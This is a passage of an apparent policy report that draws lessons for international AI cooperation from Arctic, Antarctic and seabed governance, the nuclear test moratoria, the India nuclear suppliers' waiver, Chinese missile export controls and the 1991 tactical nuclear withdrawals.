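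For now, the two groups require so little of members that a country can easily join both. That would change if Washington made access to chips or frontier models depend on leaving WAICO, or if WAICO adopted standards that American products could not meet. Kazakhstan and any other country that runs Chinese models on American chips would then have to choose.

Singapore is well placed to keep some technical work shared with China. It led two of the institute network's joint testing exercises, belongs to Pax Silica and has good relations with Beijing. In April 2025 it hosted a conference at which researchers from American companies and Chinese universities agreed on priorities for AI safety research. The network could use such meetings to publish its testing methods in full and invite Chinese institutes to repeat the exercises on open-weight models. Neither side would have to share a secret model,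 and they would find out where their grading differs before an incident made the differences urgent.

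## How have rivals cooperated in the Arctic, in Antarctica and on the seabed?

International AI bodies and agreements are too new to show how cooperation between rivals holds up over decades. Older arrangements for the polar regions and the deep seabed have lasted through wars and changes of government. Each began with only some states as members or still lacks an important one.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Main promise | How members check |
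|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 12 states at first, 58 now | No military activity and no new territorial claims | They inspect one another's stations |
| Seabed rules of the law of the sea convention, in force since 1994 | About 170 parties, without the United States | Mine only under an international contract | Mining companies report to an international authority |
| Arctic Council, 1996 | Eight Arctic states | Joint work on the environment and development | No binding duties to check |
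| Ilulissat Declaration, 2008 | Five states with coasts on the Arctic Ocean | Settle claims under the law of the sea | No procedure |
| Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement, 2018 | Nine states and the EU | No commercial fishing for at least 16 years | Each controls its own ships |

### The law of the sea in the Arctic

In August 2007 a Russian expedition planted a flag on the seabed at the North Pole. The summer ice was shrinking quickly, and some governments and interest groups wanted stronger rules for the region, perhaps a treaty like the one for Antarctica. The states with coasts on the Arctic Ocean (Canada, Denmark through Greenland, Norway, Russia and the United States) responded in May 2008 with the Arctic Ocean Conference's *The Ilulissat Declaration* (2008). They committed themselves to the law of the sea and to "the orderly settlement of any possible overlapping claims", and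 saw "no need" for a comprehensive new legal regime.

The United States could accept the declaration although it has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the other four states had ratified. The declaration refers to "the law of the sea" in general and does not name the convention. The US government already treated much of the convention as customary law, so it took on no new duty and did not need a Senate vote.

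The five states also shared an interest in keeping others out. Regehr (2018) writes in *Ilulissat and Arctic Amity Ten Years Later* that they wanted to prevent an Arctic treaty shaped largely by states from outside the region. The law of the sea suited them because it gives coastal states rights over the resources of their continental shelves. Finland, Iceland and Sweden, which have Arctic territory but no coast on the Arctic Ocean, did not take part in the meeting.

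The declaration has no inspections or deadlines, so the five states' behaviour is the only test of whether it works. Norway and Russia agreed on a boundary in the Barents Sea in 2010, ending a dispute that dated from 1957, and Canada and Denmark divided a small disputed island in 2022. Russia, Canada and Denmark have overlapping claims to the seabed around the North Pole and have submitted them to the UN commission that reviews such claims. The declaration explains only part of this cooperation, since each state had its own reasons to follow rules that favoured it.

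According to UNCLOS Debate's *The Arctic's Changing Landscape Addressing New Maritime Challenges*, the United States lacks the legal power to contest other states' claims because it is outside the convention. In December 2023, the United States announced the outer limits of its own extended continental shelf without submitting them to the commission, which gives other governments less reason to accept them.

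### What the Arctic Council achieved

The eight Arctic states founded the Arctic Council in 1996 with a non-binding declaration. Six organisations of Indigenous peoples take part in its work, but only the governments decide, and they do so by consensus. The Council may take up any common Arctic issue except military security. Khorrami points out in *The Future of Arctic Governance in a Fractured Geopolitical Landscape* that it has no permanent budget, legal status or means of enforcement.

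It still produced a lot. Two studies published by Harvard's Belfer Center in 2026 examine the Council and what has happened to it. In the first, Balton and Haig (2026), in *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*, count more than 130 cooperative projects, including large environmental clean-ups. The eight governments also used the Council as a setting in which to negotiate three binding treaties:

- **Search and rescue (2011).** The parties share information, train together and help one another in emergencies.
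- **Oil spills (2013).** They prepare for spills together and assist one another in responding.
- **Science (2017).** They make it easier for researchers to work across borders, above all in Russia.

Russia and the United States jointly led the negotiations on the science treaty, three years after Russia seized Crimea. By then, Western governments had imposed sanctions and military contacts had almost ended. In *Navigating the Future of Cooperation in the Arctic*, the former American diplomat David Balton nevertheless describes 2014 to 2018 as arguably the high point of Arctic cooperation. In 2014, Canada proposed suspending Russia from the Arctic Council, but other members preferred to keep working with it.

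The Arctic Council's ban on discussing military security probably helped cooperation, because officials could work on oil spills without first agreeing about Crimea. It also meant the Council had no role when Russia rebuilt its northern bases and the Western states responded.

### The pause of 2022

Russia held the Council's rotating chair when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 3 March the other seven members stopped taking part. They could not formally expel Russia, because the Council would have needed Russia's consent. Cooperation then returned in stages:

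- **June 2022:** The seven resumed projects that did not directly involve Russia, about 60% of the total.
- **September 2023:** Norway, which had taken over the chair, let the working groups deal with Russian experts in writing.
- **2024:** The working groups began meeting regularly again, but only by video.
- **May 2025:** Denmark took the chair, and the members approved plans for 41 projects over two years.

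The members' foreign ministers have not met in the Arctic Council since 2021. Their senior Arctic officials, who used to meet two or three times a year to direct the working groups, have not met since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Balton and Haig report that work on projects is often slow. A video meeting across so many time zones can last only a few hours before somebody has to work at night, and connections in remote communities often fail.

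Russia has withheld its share of the Arctic Council secretariat's costs since 2022, and in 2025 it blocked a workshop on search and rescue that the Netherlands had proposed and other members supported. The consensus rule keeps Russia in the Council but also lets it block work that everyone else wants, even on a subject covered by a binding treaty.

The largest loss is probably scientific. Russia has about half of the Arctic's coastline, so climate models depend on measurements taken there. *Arctic Technical Cooperation Amid Geopolitical Fragmentation* (Conway, 2026), the second Belfer study, reports that all the monitoring bases in Russia that belonged to an international Arctic science network were offline by May 2024. These bases made up nearly a third of the network. Satellites can fill some of the gaps but cannot fully replace measurements on the ground.

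Balton and Haig want Western governments to let the working groups meet in person again. That would help with slow projects, but it would bring back only part of the data, because Russia has imposed its own restrictions. Conway describes a September 2025 law that lets Russia's security services closely monitor scientists' contacts with foreigners. Russian authorities also arrested Aleksei Dudarev, a public health researcher, for treason after he contributed to the Council's monitoring programme, which gives other Russian scientists good reason to avoid the programme.

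Russia blames the Western members for the Arctic Council's condition. But Vladislav Maslennikov of the Russian foreign ministry said Russia was not trying to replace it, according to *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Russia left a similar body for the Barents region in 2023, so its decision to stay in the Council suggests it still sees some value there.

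Because the Council works by consensus, it can stall on its main subject even without a war. In 2019 the members failed for the first time to agree on a ministerial declaration, reportedly because the United States would not accept language on climate change. In May 2025 the Trump administration again objected to any direct mention of climate change.

### A fishing ban before there was any fishing

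Russian delegates have continued to meet their Western counterparts in person under a different agreement, on Central Arctic Ocean fisheries. The agreement covers about 2.8 million square kilometres of international waters around the North Pole. Nobody has ever fished there commercially, because until recently ice covered the whole area all year.

The five Arctic coastal states first aligned their positions in talks among themselves, then invited Iceland and four others with large distant-water fishing fleets (China, Japan, South Korea and the EU). All ten signed in 2018 and promised to keep commercial fishing out of the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean for at least 16 years while they study what lives there. The ban then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects.

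Balton, who chaired the negotiations, explains the bargain in Food Manufacturing's *Arctic Fishing Treaty Keeps Russia, China, the U.S. and Others Working Together*. The United States extended the cautious approach it uses off Alaska and limited foreign ships in the region. China, Japan and South Korea gained recognition as countries with a say in the Arctic and kept the possibility of fishing there later.

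The agreement could take effect only after all ten parties had ratified it. China ratified last, and the ban began in June 2021. This minimum-participation clause protected the parties from most potential competition, because the ten included nearly every government whose fleet was likely to fish there.

Each party is responsible for ships flying its own flag, and there are no international inspectors. This weakness is limited because satellites can track ships and a trawler near the North Pole is far from any port where it could sell its catch. The parties also promise to discourage fishing by ships from other countries, though they cannot impose the ban on a state that has not accepted it.

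The timing made the central Arctic agreement much easier, because no company had to take a ship out of service and no port lost income. In the Bering Sea, by contrast, fleets from several countries were already catching pollock in a patch of international waters between Alaska and Russia in the 1980s. The states concerned did not sign a treaty until 1994, after the stock had collapsed.

For the same reason, the agreement has not yet shown that its parties will give up anything valuable. It will be tested if scientists find enough fish to support an industry. The parties are already writing rules for limited exploratory fishing, and from 2037 a single objection could stop the ban from continuing.

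All ten have met every year since 2022, most recently in Brussels in June 2026. Balton and Haig ask why Western governments accept Russian experts at these meetings but not at the Council's working groups. One likely reason is publicity. In 2022, taking part in the Council meant attending meetings under a Russian chair, whereas few people notice a meeting about fish surveys.

### Bargains from the Cold War

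Conway compares the present with three earlier agreements between the Soviet Union and Western states. In the 1970s, Norway and the Soviet Union claimed the same part of the Barents Sea, while overfishing was destroying the sea's cod and haddock stocks. In 1977 they agreed to regulate fishing in a 67,500-square-kilometre "Grey Zone" without deciding whose waters it was. A spy scandal nearly ended the first round of talks, and Soviet crews boarded Norwegian fishing boats in the disputed area before the last round. Norway and Russia still manage the stocks together.

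The 1973 polar bear agreement, which is still in force, requires little of its five parties. Each enforces the hunting limits under its own law, and none inspects the others.

The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that began in 1957, dealt with more sensitive subjects. About 10,000 scientists from 67 countries took part. The Soviet Union ran 70% of the programme's 40 northern research stations, but it withheld weather observations from sensitive Arctic sites until the mid-1980s. The United States rejected research flights between Murmansk and Alaska because they might have exposed its missile defences. Soviet institutes made up for some of the missing data by supplying more of the kinds they were allowed to share. Both countries' armed forces had reason to support the exchange because they needed to know about Arctic weather, ocean currents and magnetism.

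Conway concludes from these cases that technical cooperation lasts when its scope is narrow, experts have some freedom and governments tolerate unequal contributions. This is plausible, but all three cases are successes. Judging how much those features mattered would require comparing these cases with narrow, expert-led projects that failed.

### The Antarctic Treaty

The Geophysical Year also led to the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in Washington on 1 December 1959. Seven of them claimed territory on the continent: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing and recognised nobody else's claims, but each reserved the right to make one. The other signatories were Belgium, Japan and South Africa.

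The twelve original signatories left the question of who owned what unsettled. Under Article IV of the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), parties keep their claims but need not recognise each other's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one. Building a research station therefore gives a country no legal advantage, so its rivals have less reason to build one nearby in response.

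The Antarctic Treaty applies to the area south of 60°S. It bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Soldiers may still go there to support research, and several countries use their armed forces to supply their stations. This makes inspection important, because a military aircraft on the ice could be delivering food or weapons.

#### How inspection works

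Any of the twelve original members may appoint its own citizens as observers, as may any later member that does substantial research in Antarctica. The observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to all areas of the continent. They can inspect any station and its equipment, and any ship or aircraft loading or unloading in Antarctica. Governments that may appoint observers may also observe any area from the air.

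Observers answer only to the courts of the country that sent them, so the country they are inspecting cannot arrest them. Each party must also announce its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment in advance. If observers found undeclared soldiers, that by itself would be evidence of a violation.

States that distrust each other can inspect one another's activities under the Antarctic Treaty, which created no international inspectorate. New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963. American observers followed in January 1964, and the stations they visited included Soviet ones. American inspectors have reported no banned military activity.

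Governments risked less by allowing such access in Antarctica than they would have at home, because the continent had no permanent population, weapons factories or military secrets for inspectors to discover. The Soviet Union accepted open inspection there in 1959 while still refusing it on its own territory.

#### Why the treaty has lasted

The Antarctic Treaty could enter into force only when all twelve signatories had ratified it, so none had to accept the freeze on claims while another remained free of it. Argentina, Australia and Chile were the last to ratify, on 23 June 1961. The treaty provides for withdrawal only after a proposed amendment has failed to take effect, and a state must then give two years' notice.

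The Antarctic Treaty survived the 1982 Falklands War between Argentina and the United Kingdom, which have rival claims in Antarctica. The fighting stayed north of the treaty area, and both countries remained parties. In 1991 the members also agreed to ban mining in Antarctica. It is hard to know how much of this peace the treaty caused, since extracting minerals under the ice would have been extremely expensive anyway.

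In the 1980s, Malaysia campaigned at the UN against the Antarctic Treaty, which it saw as a rich countries' club, and wanted Antarctica to belong to all humanity. The treaty's members responded partly by admitting more states. China and India joined in 1983, and Malaysia joined in 2011.

Of the 58 parties to the Antarctic Treaty, only the original twelve and 17 others with substantial research programmes take part in decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026). At their meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, they could not agree to let Canada, Belarus and Turkey join them in making decisions, Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* reports.

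The Antarctic system now fails to make new rules because they need unanimity. At the meeting in Hiroshima, China opposed special protection for emperor penguins, which are endangered, and Russia supported China. Nearly 120,000 tourists visited Antarctica in the 2024–25 season, but on tourism the meeting adopted only a resolution urging countries to share information.

The separate commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean has a similar problem. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that the commission has gone ten years in a row without creating a new protected area. The requirement for unanimity has preserved the ban on military activity, since a single state can also block any attempt to weaken the ban.

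### Seabed mining with a major outsider

Parts of the deep ocean floor hold nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The 1982 law of the sea convention treats the international seabed as the common heritage of humanity and puts mining there under the International Seabed Authority. This seabed lies under about 54% of the world's oceans, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026).

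President Reagan rejected the seabed mining rules in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. They would have made mining companies share technology, limited how much they could produce and set up an international mining company to compete with them. A later conference could also have changed the terms without American consent. The United Kingdom and West Germany also refused to sign the convention, while other industrial countries signed but did not ratify it.

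#### The small agreements of the 1980s

Several Western states had passed laws allowing their own companies to explore the seabed, so two governments might license the same site. In 1982 the United States, the United Kingdom, France and West Germany agreed on how to resolve overlapping applications. Two years later, Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands joined them in a broader agreement, the Provisional Understanding. Each of the eight promised not to license a site that another had already licensed. They notified one another of applications and consulted before approving them.

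The arrangement could protect members' companies only from other members. The commission preparing the new Authority declared in 1985 that it would not recognise claims made outside the convention. The Soviet Union supported the convention, but in 1987 it settled the overlaps between its mining area and those of the Western companies without either side having to accept the other's legal position.

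The United States licensed four groups of companies in 1984, but none mined commercially because metal prices had fallen and the technology was expensive. The small agreements therefore prevented conflicts over exploration, but they were never tested by a dispute over valuable metals.

#### The revision of 1994

By the early 1990s, nearly all the states that had ratified the convention were developing countries. It was about to enter into force without most of the governments that had the money and technology for seabed mining. Negotiators therefore rewrote the mining rules in a separate agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted in July 1994.

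The new agreement dropped the production limits and the compulsory sharing of technology. The international mining company would have to work through joint ventures, and member states no longer had to finance its first mine. Groups of states with particular interests, such as major consumers or investors, gained the power to block decisions in the Authority's council. The agreement also reserved a council seat for the country with the largest economy, which would be the United States if it joined.

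Germany, Japan, France, the United Kingdom and most other industrial states then became parties to the convention. President Clinton signed the new agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but the Senate has never voted on either. The revision therefore brought in most of the club's members but not the United States, which led it. It also weakened the American position, because parties to the convention must not recognise mining rights obtained outside the convention.

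#### American licensing since 2025

The Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts, but it has not finished its rules for commercial mining. The Metals Company, based in Canada, was exploring under two such contracts, sponsored by the Pacific states of Nauru and Tonga. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining. Within days, the company's American subsidiary applied for permission under a 1980 US law. The American government treats seabed mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas, as Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains.

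The head of the Authority objected, and China said that the American action violated international law. In July 2025 the Authority's council asked its legal and technical experts to examine whether any companies were breaking their contracts. The Authority cannot punish the United States, which never joined the convention and so has no obligations to the Authority under it.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency that issues the American licences, has moved the applications forward in several steps:

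- **Spring 2026:** It found that a combined application to explore and mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific met all the legal requirements. The company's first mining application had covered about 25,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.
- **May 2026:** It certified an exploration application for a second area of about 122,000 square kilometres. This allowed it to begin an environmental review but did not grant a licence.
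- **November 2026:** The company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

NOAA official Erik Noble gave a slower timetable. He told an industry conference that the agency would certify its first mining application within two months and issue its first mining permit within 12 months, according to Amanda van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. The two accounts are consistent if the December decision is only a certification. NOAA would then still have to publish a draft environmental review and invite comments before it could allow mining.

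Opposition inside the United States could slow it further. On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA over its certification of an exploration application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The groups say the agency withheld documents the public had a right to review.

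In November the administration also awarded its first seabed exploration leases in American federal waters, after a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that environmentalists have vowed to stop the deal. These leases do not conflict with the Authority's rules, because the United States has rights over the seabed near its own coasts.

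The dispute over seabed mining in international waters is about who may grant permission. Verification is a lesser difficulty, because a mining ship has to stay above its site for months, where satellites can see it, and the company wants investors to know where it is.

Other countries can still make it harder to rely on an American permit. The Metals Company depends on Allseas, a Swiss-based firm, for its mining ship, and has arranged to process nodules at a smelter in Japan. Switzerland and Japan are both parties to the convention, so each would have to decide whether its companies may handle metals mined without the Authority's approval. The company has also kept ties with the Authority, and in April 2026 it submitted a decade of biological and geochemical samples to the Authority's public database.

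## How have arms limits worked with important states outside the treaty?

Arms limits are a harder test than the polar agreements, because governments must give up weapons they already own or want. Some limits have still affected states that never joined the treaty. Governments have observed a test ban that is not in force, accepted inspections in return for trade, followed the rules of a group that would not admit them, and matched each other's cuts without signing anything. Others have kept using weapons that most countries have banned.

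### A test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. By October 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 named states ratify it. Nine of them have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

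The Central Arctic fisheries agreement required all ten parties to ratify it before it took effect, and they did. The test ban treaty has a similar clause, but it lets any of 44 states block the treaty by not ratifying it. One of them is India, which said during the negotiations that it would not sign.

The main nuclear powers stopped testing anyway. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Each declared a moratorium, a promise to stop testing that it can withdraw at any time. India and Pakistan did the same after their tests in 1998, and North Korea announced a moratorium in 2018. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Spaulding (2026) calculates in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* that in January 2026 the current period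 without a known nuclear explosion became the longest since the first explosion in 1945.

International law explains only part of this restraint. Signatories have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* points out that this duty binds the United States, China and Russia, but not India, Pakistan or North Korea.

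Self-interest probably matters more for the United States. It conducted more than half of all nuclear tests, and it can maintain its warheads with computer simulations and experiments that produce no chain reaction. China has conducted about 45 tests, so it would probably learn more than the United States from a new round of testing.

### What the monitoring network can detect

The treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the network that would check compliance. Of 337 planned facilities, 307 are certified. They measure vibrations in the ground and sound waves in the oceans and air, and sample the air for radioactive material. Russia finished its share of the network, with 32 certified facilities, in December 2023, weeks after revoking its ratification, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

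The network detected all six North Korean tests, but it can miss smaller explosions. On 6 February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) put the detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. In October 2025 it had stated, less precisely, that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion" (CTBTO, 2025).

A state can also muffle a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. In a 1966 American test, a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold. With the same reduction, a 500-tonne explosion would produce about the same signal as a seven-tonne one. Digging such a cavity in secret is difficult, but a government that managed it could keep a test's signal well below the network's detection threshold.

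### The strain on the moratoria since 2023

Russian officials said that Russia withdrew its ratification in response to two decades of American failure to ratify, and that it would resume testing only if the United States did. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume testing on an "equal basis" with Russia and China. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) notes that it was at first unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests.

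In February 2026 American officials accused Russia and China of breaking their nuclear testing moratoria. They said Russia had carried out experiments that released a small amount of nuclear energy, and that China had conducted a decoupled test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. For the Chinese test, they cited a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan, which they thought looked like a single explosion rather than an earthquake or mining. China denied the accusation and, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, urged the United States to renew its own commitment to the moratorium.

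On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but said that it could not determine their cause with confidence from its network's data. The Japan Institute of International Affairs notes in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) that the coordinates lie well over 100 kilometres from the test site. This weakens the American case, although location estimates for such faint signals are rough. The treaty allows inspections of suspicious sites only once it is in force, so the states that refuse to ratify it are also blocking inspections that could check their accusations against one another.

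Some analysts believe the cheating is real and long-standing. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, cites American reports going back to 1999, but the 1999 report he quotes concluded only that Chinese tests "may be continuing".

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a test. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the term to mean any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Under that standard, a test can be illegal even if it releases less energy than a few kilograms of TNT, which is too little for any seismic network to detect from another country. The association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites, without waiting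 for the treaty to enter into force.

The moratoria were still in place in late 2026. On 30 September, the US nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that the agency used a large cavity about 300 metres down to imitate decoupling, and that Washington had still not made clear whether it would resume nuclear explosions. In November, Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, where the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

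### India's bargain with the nuclear suppliers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only the five states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has always refused. In 1974 it tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules for nuclear exports. In 1992 the group tightened its rules so that a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status could buy nuclear goods only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This cut off India, Pakistan and Israel from most nuclear trade.

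President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed in July 2005 to reopen that trade for India. The United States needed the suppliers' consent, and the group's 45 governments gave it by consensus on 6 September 2008. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several others had wanted stricter conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had promised:

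- **Inspection:** India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones.
- **Exports:** It would follow the group's export rules and would not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, to states without it.
- **Weapons:** It would continue its moratorium on testing and work towards a treaty to end the production of bomb material.

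India kept its weapons and decided which nuclear facilities to call civilian. Its plan put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. In return, suppliers could sell India reactors, fuel and equipment for the inspected facilities. The Pakistani research institute CISS objects that the plan left out the other eight power reactors, as well as two breeder reactors and key enrichment and reprocessing plants.

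The waiver also does not oblige members to stop selling to India if it tests another nuclear weapon, though they would meet and consult. American law does require a cut-off unless the president waives the requirement, so Squassoni (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*, concluded that American exports could stop while other countries kept trading.

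#### Did the deal reward staying out?

Many states had given up nuclear weapons partly because membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them access to civilian nuclear technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) criticised the deal with India because it saw the limits on trade as a way to reward states that kept their promises. The deal gave India access to this trade while letting it keep its weapons. Squassoni (2008) wrote in *Missed Opportunity* that India had gained many of the treaty's rights and none of its responsibilities. Critics also feared that imported fuel for civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs.

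Defenders replied that the old policy had failed to disarm India, so some inspection was better than none. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called the inspection agreement "good for non-proliferation". Looking back after fifteen years, Tellis (2023) argues in *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement* that the non-proliferation regime survived and that American relations with India improved greatly.

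The record since 2008 partly supports both sides. No state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to seek a deal like India's, which the most pessimistic critics had feared. India has not tested a nuclear weapon, though it had already stopped testing ten years before the waiver. But its arsenal has grown from an estimated 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025. The waiver did not slow that growth, and slowing it was not the American government's main aim. Tellis explains that Washington saw a nuclear-armed India as a counterweight to China.

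The deal also brought rivalry into the suppliers' group. Hibbs (2017) writes that the group avoided geopolitical confrontation for its first twenty years, but that disputes among the United States, Russia and China later entered its debates, largely because of India. China went ahead with more reactors for Pakistan, although Pakistan had no waiver. India applied to join the group in 2016, and Pakistan applied within days. China blocked India's application on the grounds that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

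The United States gained less trade from its nuclear deal with India than it expected. The Diplomat's *The India-US Nuclear Deal* (2025) notes that after twenty years the agreement had produced no American-designed reactors in India. A 2010 Indian law deterred private firms by letting the operator of a damaged plant seek compensation from its suppliers. Russia's state-owned supplier accepted the risk and kept building. The supplier countries had granted India's exemption in advance, so they had little left to offer when they wanted something more from India.

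### China and missile exports

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its members, now 35, share export rules but have no treaty or inspectors. Under the rules, members should almost always refuse to export a complete missile able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and should review sales of parts case by case.

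China, which was outside the group, had sold Saudi Arabia missiles that could fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and in the early 1990s it was helping Pakistan acquire a shorter-range model, the M-11. The United States put pressure on China by imposing trade sanctions on Chinese companies in 1991. It lifted them in 1992 after Beijing promised in writing to observe the group's guidelines, but imposed new sanctions in 1993 over deliveries to Pakistan.

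The United States and China disagreed about what China had promised. Chinese officials said that the M-11's range was below the 300-kilometre limit. But a missile's range depends on the weight of its load, so one that can carry 800 kilograms just under 300 kilometres can carry 500 kilograms farther. In October 1994 China accepted that the limit applied to how far a missile could carry 500 kilograms, whatever its advertised range, and the United States lifted the sanctions again.

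In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons, and the United States agreed to resume licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. Within a year the United States had accused a Chinese company of supplying Pakistan's missile programme and imposed new sanctions. In August 2002 China published export regulations with a control list close to that of the Missile Technology Control Regime. It applied to join the regime in 2004. Members decide by consensus, and the United States and others doubted that China enforced its rules, so China remains outside.

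China's exports changed most for complete missiles, which are large and easy to identify. It largely stopped exporting those covered by the rules after the mid-1990s, although press reports describe a sale of newer missiles to Saudi Arabia in 2007, apparently with American consent. Exports of parts and materials have remained a problem, and the United States penalised Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme in 2023 and 2024.

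Such cases are hard for outsiders to judge. A shipment of special steel or a machine for winding rocket casings can have a civilian buyer, and the American evidence usually comes from secret intelligence. Even accurate evidence may not show whether the Chinese government approved a sale, ignored it or did not know about it. China regards the sanctions as illegitimate and does not belong to a body where the two sides could examine a case together.

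Exclusion has also weakened China's reasons to comply. China adopted most of the rules but gained no vote on changes to them, and it has said it is bound only by the commitments it made itself. India also aligned its export controls with the group's, but it became a member in 2016.

### The withdrawals of 1991

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had treaties on long-range and medium-range missiles, but none on tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, short-range missiles and depth charges. After hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev that August, American officials worried about who would control thousands of small warheads if the Soviet Union broke up. A treaty would have taken too long, because the two countries had needed about nine years to agree on their latest one, on long-range weapons.

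President George H. W. Bush therefore acted alone. On 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-based tactical warheads (about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for short-range missiles). It would also remove about 500 tactical weapons from ships and submarines. He invited Gorbachev to do the same but did not make the American cuts depend on it. Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar promises and a one-year pause in nuclear testing. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin repeated the promises for Russia and added to them.

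Both sides acted quickly. By May 1992 Russia said it had moved the tactical weapons in the other former Soviet republics to its own territory, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. The weapons had become less useful. After German reunification, most of the American artillery shells in Europe could reach only friendly territory, so Bush could give them up whatever Moscow did.

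Nobody checked the destruction of the warheads, and the two sides did not exchange figures for what they had at the start. Estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 range from about 15,000 to nearly 22,000. Without a starting figure, proof that Russia had destroyed 13,000 warheads would have left Washington unsure whether 2,000 or almost 9,000 remained.

This became a political problem once relations worsened. Russia says it cut its tactical weapons by three-quarters. The US State Department has accused it of keeping warheads for ground-based missiles that it had promised to eliminate, while Russian officials have described the 1991 steps as goodwill, not obligations. When the US Senate approved a new treaty on long-range weapons in 2010, it told the president to seek talks on tactical ones, but those talks never began. Most outside estimates put Russia's current stock at 1,000 to 2,000 tactical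 warheads, compared with about 200 for the United States.

Russia and the United States have since begun to reverse parts of the withdrawal, without breaking any treaty. In 2023 Russia announced that it was moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, three decades after removing the Soviet ones. The United States retired its last nuclear cruise missile for submarines in the early 2010s, but Congress has since funded work on a new one.

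### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans mines that explode when a person steps on or touches them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans most weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, because many of the bombs lie unexploded and injure civilians years later. More than 160 states have joined the first and about 110 the second. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither.

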